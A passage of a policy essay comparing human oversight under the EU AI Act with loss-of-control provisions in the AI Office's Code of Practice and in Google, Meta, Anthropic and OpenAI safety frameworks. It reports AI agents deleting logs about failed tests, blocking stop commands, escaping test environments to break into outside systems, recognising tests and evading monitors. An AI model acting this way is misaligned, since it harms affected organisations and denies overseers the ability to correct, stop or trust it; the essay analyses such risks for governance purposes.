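The report's wording spread too. Its 2025 edition described general-purpose systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control". The Shanghai statement from later that year repeats that phrase. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda that Bengio co-wrote, uses "outside of human control", followed by the report's phrase "with no clear path to regaining control".

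Some people and organisations took part in both debates. Scharre, a prominent commentator on autonomous weapons, gave feedback on the July 2023 paper that Biden's order closely resembles, and later commented on the order. The Future of Life Institute supported work on weapons and on off switches, and organised the Asilomar conference. On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden's order, it and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing three US policies against both "present harms" and "emerging threats".

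The letter was needed because the two camps did not already share an agenda. Anderljung and colleagues also treated the two agendas as separate. They called for urgent action on the risks of current AI systems but presented their own proposals as a complement, aimed at a small number of very expensive models. These contacts show that particular people knew each other's work, but finding out how often the two communities wrote papers together or cited each other would take a systematic count of authors and references.

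### Did the idea move?

The evidence that "human control" moved from ethics guidelines into the debate on loss of control is weak. The phrase in the AI Act came from the Bletchley Declaration, the one in the Shanghai statement came from the safety report, and the one in Biden's order very probably came from the July paper. All three sources were already about capable systems escaping human direction. The only documented path between the two debates led the other way, into the guidelines, from Asilomar through AI4People to the EU's expert group.

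Koulu suggests that fear of losing control already lay beneath the EU's ethical language. If she is right, the question is partly moot, because there was less to transfer. But her evidence is about how officials phrased their texts, and it can't explain where the specific concerns of 2023, such as deception and self-copying, came from. The literature on corrigibility had discussed deception, and agents that build other systems, in 2015.

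Drafters may also have applied old words to a worry that was older than the guidelines but whose present name was fairly new. Most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed didn't use the term "loss of control", even when they described the idea, and the team suspects that the term is too recent in this sense. Engineers had used it for decades for other things. In road safety it can mean a car that turns away from its driver's intended path, in aviation an aircraft that leaves its flight path, and in the nuclear industry a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. AI researchers may have picked up the phrase from engineering as easily as from any debate about human dignity.

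"Human oversight" is a stronger example. In 2019 it meant something an organisation owed to people. In Seoul, ministers kept this established ethical meaning but also used the term for something a model could evade.

The dated texts best fit an account in which the two meanings developed separately and then met. They appeared under different headings of the same list in 2017, in adjoining paragraphs at Bletchley in 2023, and then in a single paragraph in Seoul. By 2025 California had listed them as alternative ways for a model to cause the same catastrophe. The published texts use the phrase "meaningful human oversight" without arguing that such oversight would work against deceptive models. Drafting records could still change this account, for example by showing that the Seoul negotiators took the phrase from the EU's guidelines or the weapons talks and made that argument.

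## Two meanings of control in the EU AI Act

EU legislators added the Bletchley phrase about control to the AI Act, which already contained an older kind of human control. Article 14 requires that a person be able to supervise and overrule certain AI systems. Another chapter requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for severe risks, including people losing control of the model itself. Lawmakers wrote Article 14 before the rules for general-purpose models, but it will take effect after them.

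Both parts rely on two legal roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A *deployer* uses an AI system for professional purposes.

### Article 14 and the recruiter

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). Others do sensitive work in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants and a bank's credit-scoring model are examples of the second kind.

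Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and record-keeping. Oversight has to work during both normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. Before the sale, the company has to work out what oversight the tool needs, given its risks, its autonomy and the setting. It must build some measures into the tool where this is technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which parts of an application lowered the score. It can leave others to the chain, such as having someone read every tenth rejected application. The chain's recruiter must then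 be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. *Understand and monitor the tool.* She knows that it handles career breaks badly, and she can notice if it suddenly starts rejecting nearly everyone over 50.
2. *Stay aware of automation bias.* The tool or its instructions warn her about it.
3. *Interpret the output.* She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a place in the ranking.
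4. *Disregard or override it.* She can invite an applicant whom the tool put last, or decide not to use it for a particular job.
5. *Intervene or stop it.* If it starts sending out rejections by mistake, she can halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The chain has its own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so it can't leave the ranking to a trainee who has no power to change it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it has to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The recruiter can therefore stop the tool for an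 afternoon, and her employer may have to stop using it until someone has dealt with the risk. (Banks get lighter treatment. They fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.)

These duties address part of Koulu's complaint that the EU's earlier texts ignored what overseers need. But they fall on the two companies, and the Act gives the recruiter abilities without specifying when she should use them. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft law against the problems of public service organisations, had already criticised it for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The adopted text still leaves most of this to employers. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, lists documentation of human oversight among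 the things smaller companies lack. Better records would help an inspector identify who was responsible for a rejection, but they wouldn't show how carefully the recruiter had read the application.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This puts people in the loop, whereas the recruiter may be only on the loop. However, some of the most likely uses of the technology are in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

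Article 14 would also help someone in the engineer's position, if it applied to her agent. It requires a way to stop the system, and it mentions "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which could include an agent deleting its logs. But it doesn't address a system that conceals the anomaly from the overseer or bypasses the stop button.

### Postponed to December 2027

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, according to the Slovenian regulator (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu,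 *Article 14*).

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. For Article 14, a standard could turn a phrase like "effectively overseen" into something a company can test. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and other support were available, with a delay of at most 16 months for systems listed in Annex III. The new date is the full 16 months later. Meanwhile, Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guidance on applying Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

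Some tools may be exempt for longer. According to the Commission's guidance from before the amendment, the high-risk rules cover systems already on the market at the start date only if someone later modifies them significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030 regardless.) If the same principle holds for the new date, the supermarket chain could buy a ranking tool in 2027 and use it for years without the recruiter gaining any of the five abilities.

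The rules on the most capable models were not delayed. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU therefore began to regulate the risk of losing control of models well before job applicants could benefit from Article 14.

### Models with systemic risk

The second part of the Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The law presumes that models above a certain threshold have such capabilities. The European Commission can designate others based on their test results, number of users or access to tools.

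Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. These duties require the provider to control the model as a whole, but they don't require a person to review what it does for a particular user. The article itself doesn't mention human oversight or loss of control.

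Loss of control appears in Recital 110 and in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finalised in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Other companies must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

### Four drafts of a list

Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with companies, governments and civil society. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The experts' list of risks that every signatory must assess changed from draft to draft.

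The first draft of the Code, of November 2024, listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, called the risk "loss of human oversight" and kept discrimination on the list. In March 2025 the third draft returned to "loss of control". It put discrimination on a second list, with other risks to fundamental rights, and companies only had to consider the risks on that list. The final Code also has two lists. The compulsory one has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

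The change from "oversight" back to "control" affects what a company has to look for. People can lose oversight of a model just because nobody reads its logs. The final definition refers to directing, modifying or shutting down a model, so good records alone would not show that people have control of it.

The demotion of fundamental rights was more disputed. Civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei. They argued that the drafters were making optional what lawmakers had required. The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports both sides. It includes fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm, which supports the critics. But it also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which supports the drafters, because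 a bank can discriminate against thousands of people with a very simple scoring model.

It was therefore reasonable to leave ordinary discrimination in lending and hiring mainly to the high-risk rules. But those rules were a year away when the Code was finished and have since been postponed to December 2027, so the gap is longer than the drafters could have expected. Under the final Code, a company must still list possible risks, but discrimination leads to further duties only if the company itself identifies it as a systemic risk.

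### What a signatory must do about loss of control

If the developer of the model behind the engineer's agent has signed the Code and is preparing a more capable version, it must first write a safety and security framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework.

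The developer then has to describe how control might fail. For example, an agent might delete logs inside a customer's network and block the command to stop. The developer has to test for this with state-of-the-art methods that examine both what the model can do and what it tends to do. It could place the model in a simulated software firm, give it a test suite it can't pass honestly, and check whether the model tampers with the records. Another accepted method is to experiment with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

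Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and compares the result with its own criteria. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do and users may get around the safeguards. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and assess the risk again.

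Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with minimal safety constraints. It must also report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

The Code addresses the engineer's problem in far more detail than Article 14 does, but it lets each company choose the level of risk it will accept. The company has to justify that choice to a regulator, but this constrains it only if the regulator has enough staff and expertise to disagree. The Code also brings back the governance meaning of control in another form, by requiring each company to make named parts of its organisation responsible for overseeing and managing risk. People inside the developer are now accountable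 for the decision to build and release the model.

### Where the two parts meet

An AI agent can fall under both parts of the Act. The Commission's guidance treats agents as ordinary AI systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and for models both apply, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The results differ a good deal from case to case:

| Case | Articles 14 and 26 | Article 55 and the Code |
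|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks applicants with a small model of its own | Apply from December 2027 | Do not apply |
| Hiring agent that one company builds on another's frontier model | Apply from December 2027 to the agent's provider and the employer | Apply to the model's developer |
| The engineer's coding agent, built on a frontier model | Do not apply, because software development is not a listed area | Apply to the model's developer |
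| Model that its developer is still testing before release | Do not apply | Disputed |

The engineer's agent can delete files on the firm's servers, yet Article 14 doesn't entitle her to a stop button, because ordinary software work isn't on the high-risk list. She has to rely on what the model's developer did months earlier. The recruiter with the hiring agent will eventually have both protections, but only if the companies share information. The agent's provider must explain the agent's limitations to the employer, and these may include the underlying model's tendency to misreport its work.

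The company building the agent may not receive that information. Under the Code, a model's developer has 14 days to answer a request for documentation from a company that builds on the model. The standard form covers matters such as architecture, training data and intended uses. The developer reports tests for deception or resistance to shutdown to the AI Office, and has to publish only a summary of that report, if publication is needed to reduce risks. The company can ask the developer for clarification, but it needs to know what to ask about.

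The Act connects the regulators of systems and models more closely. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the model inside it, and the Office must supply anything relevant within 30 days. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both, except in areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts.

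The division also affects how people can complain. The AI Office's general complaints form excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Companies that build products on a model can complain about those breaches, and people with a professional connection to the developer can report them anonymously. The engineer, who only uses an agent, can do neither unless her firm also builds on the model. An applicant rejected by an independent vendor's tool would normally turn to a national authority, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

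### Models that have not left the laboratory

A model can cause harm before anyone outside its developer has used it, but the Act is hard to interpret on this point. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) also excludes such models from the scope of the law. A model that breaks out of a test before release seems to fit this description.

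Other passages suggest the opposite. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would be odd if nothing that happened during development counted. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

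A developer that lets an unreleased frontier model write the company's software might therefore already have the duties in Article 55, while a developer that only tests the same model might not. This distinction is awkward for agents because a realistic test involves giving the agent work to do. The duty to assess risks from development is also much easier to enforce once a company has sold the model, but an escape during testing may have happened months earlier.

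### Enforcement since August 2026

The question became urgent almost as soon as the Commission could enforce the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case, which Google disclosed in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed its way into the systems of three real companies, apparently taking them for part of the exercise. The companies were hacked even though this looks more like a misunderstanding of the task than an attempt to escape supervision.

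From 2 August the Commission could demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to a report the week before (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

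On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their advanced models under control" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers about "incidents of loss of control of models", as the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page describes them. This broad use of the term fits the Code's definition better than the International AI Safety Report's stricter one, since nothing reported about the incidents suggests that control was very hard to regain.

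Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, used both vocabularies in one sentence. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said in Dublin, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Her examples of the AI Office's questions all concerned the developers: security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

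By early December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and had announced no fine or recall. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests, so the Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies to models being tested.

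## What company safety frameworks mean by loss of control

Companies began writing rules for dangerous models before the EU asked them to. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research institute GovAI. Such a framework sets out how a company tests its strongest models and what it will do when they become dangerous. To test for "loss of control", a company has to decide which abilities would let a model escape its developer's control, whereas governments could leave the term vague in a declaration.

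### From a named danger to a decision

Most frameworks follow steps similar to those in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which began as the policy of its laboratory Google DeepMind. Suppose Google had built the model behind the engineer's agent and was preparing a more capable one.

1. *Name the danger.* Staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by working against its developer.
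2. *Set a capability threshold.* They determine the minimum abilities a model would need for this. Google calls the result a "critical capability level".
3. *Test for it.* Before the first release outside the company, they test the model with the kinds of tools that users are likely to give it. A lower alert threshold warns them that a later version may reach the critical level before the next full test.
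4. *Add safeguards.* Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Others, such as monitoring, limit what the model can do in use.
5. *Write a safety case.* This is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.
6. *Decide.* The "appropriate governance function" at Google approves the release or refuses it. Google doesn't disclose who belongs to it.

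### Google's changing threshold

The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. In February 2025, Google added the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control. Version 3.0, from September 2025, included exploratory levels for misalignment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged misalignment with the risks of models that can do AI research and introduced a level for "stealth and situational awareness".

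Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it works in. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. The engineer's agent showed some stealth when it deleted the log entries about the tests. A model with both abilities might find out which logs the firm reads and alter only those.

A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a model can reach the level without being caught doing anything wrong. But the model then needs only periodic risk assessments, not a safety case, because Google classes the level as "tracked", a category for harm that is significant but not severe.

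In this domain, Google requires a safety case only at two higher levels, both of which concern AI research. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Such models are a reasonable concern because a misaligned system that does AI research could influence its successors. However, a model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at research would not need a safety case for misalignment.

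Google requires safeguards against misalignment before it releases a model at any of these levels to outsiders, and before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. Of its conditions, only adequate security, which also protects against a model copying itself out of the company, applies to further development as well. In July 2026, models from other companies broke out of tests, showing that a model can do harm before anyone deploys it.

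Google can also accept a model at the tracked level without extra safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. Propensities are what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. But a model with enough situational awareness may recognise a test and behave well only during it, so evidence about propensities is least reliable at the tracked level, where Google may rely on it. At the two research levels, propensities are only one consideration among several.

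Google's framework is stricter about misalignment than about misuse in one respect. When Google assesses misuse, it may consider that other companies' models offer the same dangerous help with weaker safeguards. The framework doesn't list this consideration for misalignment, which makes sense because another company's misaligned model doesn't make Google's own any safer.

### Meta's third domain

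Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, released in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people lose "and cannot feasibly regain" the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down systems that could have a significant effect on the world. The definition resembles the EU Code's but adds the International AI Safety Report's condition that control be hard to regain.

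Meta looks for the means of control that would have to fail before a catastrophe could happen, and it currently tests for the loss of two of them. It doesn't try to list the possible catastrophes, since many may be impossible to foresee.

| What Meta could lose | How this could happen | Examples of abilities Meta tests for |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment | New abilities emerge faster than staff can test them, or tests consistently fail to predict what the model does in use | Doing AI research alone; recognising a test and its purpose; adapting answers to satisfy the testers |
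| The ability to monitor a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts the monitors, or adapts its behaviour so that they detect nothing | Recognising a monitor and its rules; interfering with it; misbehaving only where it won't notice |

The first of these failures can happen even if the models are obedient. If AI research speeds up enough, Meta's staff may lose track of what their models can do, much as Wiener's factory owner learned too late what his machine had done.

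Meta also describes the passive form of loss of control, a loss of "human oversight capacity" in which people can no longer understand, review or override AI decisions. This could happen gradually as organisations come to depend on the systems and supervisors lose their skills, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. Meta's framework treats it only as a subject for research because the company considers the methods for assessing it too immature to set a threshold. It sets no threshold for a model's escape from containment for the same reason.

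Meta tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model can finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, selectively change its test scores when asked to, or carry out a side task without doing the main task much worse. A model that can do any of these moves on to harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer or evade monitors with high consistency. Like Google, Meta treats the evasion criterion as met if the company can't rule out evasion with reasonable confidence.

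Meta gives illustrative pass marks for propensities, and they are lenient. A model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second figure is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, as "at most" suggests, a model could pass while misbehaving in half of them. Elon Musk's company xAI set a similar standard for loss of control in its August 2025 framework, which required a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK. On their own, Meta's marks would reassure few people who have to rely on the model, but Meta combines the scores with other evidence and expects to revise the marks.

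The new version, which recognised loss of control as a catastrophic risk, also changed Meta's measures for dangerous models. In 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and the prescribed measure was to stop development. A model now reaches that threshold if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. This test is easier to meet, but the measure is now "Develop with Mitigations" instead of stopping. At the "high" threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

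Meta has also promised to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including honesty and "acquiescence to shutdown", test the model against it, and report the results. The promise covers only some of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility.

### Sabotage at Anthropic, loss of control at OpenAI

Anthropic describes the danger as sabotage by "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it first on 2 December. The policy's threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. These systems must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe substantially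 more likely.

A model can reach this threshold without learning anything new if a company gives it more access and relies on it more. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

The policy says that at this threshold a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The developer can restrict the models' access, review their code, monitor them, and present evidence that they can't sabotage anything unnoticed or aren't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its eight claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models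 may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. The policy warns that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the work behind risk assessments, and says that developers should then consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), its subject includes the possibility that models will "self-improve and escape human control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk category called "loss of control" and covers the same four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to cover. OpenAI says this document focuses on specific regulatory obligations, so the category probably came from the regulator, although OpenAI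 was already concerned about the underlying danger.

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. On 28 September, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. This would cover the development stage, for which Google doesn't require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models can behave in new and unexpected ways as they become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published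 in November, describes isolated environments for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use.

### The developer as the human in control

In all of these documents, the human in control is mainly the developer, and what they control is the model. A company's executives judge whether a model is safe enough to release or use internally, whereas the loan officer and the recruiter had to judge individual decisions. The engineer who runs an agent built on that model plays almost no part in the executives' judgement.

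The AI Act and the frontier frameworks also call for different evidence. The Act's oversight rules concern the understanding, training and authority of the person overseeing the system, such as a recruiter, whereas the frameworks are mostly concerned with whether a model can get past its monitors and whether it tends to try. Google and Meta set no standard for the training or workload of the people who read the monitors' alerts, although automation bias can affect them just as it affects a loan officer.

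The older duties still appear in the frameworks' rules about management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rival companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. Meta holds its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible. Unlike the loan officer whom Elish's argument would protect, these two officers have the power to change what they answer for. Google says its responsibilities are clearly allocated but does not name the positions that hold them.

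Companies also have rules for reporting incidents. Meta maintains a response programme and reports critical incidents "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on investigating serious incidents and reporting them outside the company. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Anthropic and Meta both let employees report breaches anonymously and promise to protect them from retaliation, but the companies differ in who receives the reports. At Meta, every report eventually reaches the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who may have made the decision that the employee is complaining about. Anthropic lets staff choose among several recipients, at least one of whom must be a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

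### Who checks the companies' judgement

Critics object that these companies set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's new attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also pointed out that the framework was a weak commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. According to Fortune, the same revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

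A company's judgement also depends on the staff who exercise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbanding in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

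Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance preferred honesty about limits to promises that a company won't keep. Competition explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but it has no bearing on whether the company assesses its own models correctly. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out one of its earlier research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

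Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument after seeing non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

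The next disagreement was over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

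METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a company filing that it had met the research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and had written the day before that its newest released model probably hadn't reached the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but they show that whether a threshold counts as met depends heavily on what the company chooses to measure.

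Companies have responded to the criticism partly by giving more outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Anthropic could redact confidential material from METR's November review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the company makes the final decision.

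## The case that older rules on human oversight help

The frontier frameworks leave the final decision about a model to the company that built it, which in practice means executives under competitive pressure and staff who read alerts all day. Lawyers, engineers and accident researchers have worked for decades on how to keep such people competent, attentive and accountable. Some writers think this experience is useful against systems that might escape human control, and a few think ordinary controls could be enough. These writers are not a unified group, and the best known of them, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think poorly of the rule that a person should approve every decision.

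### Losing control by degrees

Chin and colleagues argue that control over things, including AI systems, matters mainly as a means to something else. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he can't cook. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner doesn't control the lottery, because the win was luck. One person, a company, a research community or humanity as a whole may set the goals.

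Control in this sense has four requirements. Suppose the bank's directors want to lend to people who will repay, and to treat everyone fairly.

1. *Setting and resetting goals.* The directors must be able to decide what the bank aims for and to change their minds. They lose some of this ability if they overestimate their scoring model and commit the bank to targets it can't meet.
2. *A working control loop.* The bank has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. A biased score distorts the sensing, and officers who no longer practise judging files make worse decisions.
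3. *Requisite variety.* This term from cybernetics means having enough capacity, and enough different responses, to deal with whatever gets in the way. If applicants send in thousands of AI-generated payslips, ten officers can't check them.
4. *Aligned parts.* Departments, contractors and software must work towards the bank's goals and not against one another. Air Canada's chatbot failed this requirement when it gave discounts that broke company policy.

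The third requirement leads Chin and colleagues to conclude that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. For example, courts have received large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence, and journals have received fake submissions. The courts have less control than before, even though no AI system has gained control of them in this way.

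Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about gradual disempowerment in 2025. In Chin and colleagues' summary, incentives within the economy, culture and the state could cause each to drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has less reason to care whether its citizens can work if AI systems do most of the work. This can happen without any AI deceiving anyone, so it is the passive form of loss of control on the scale of a civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's influence.

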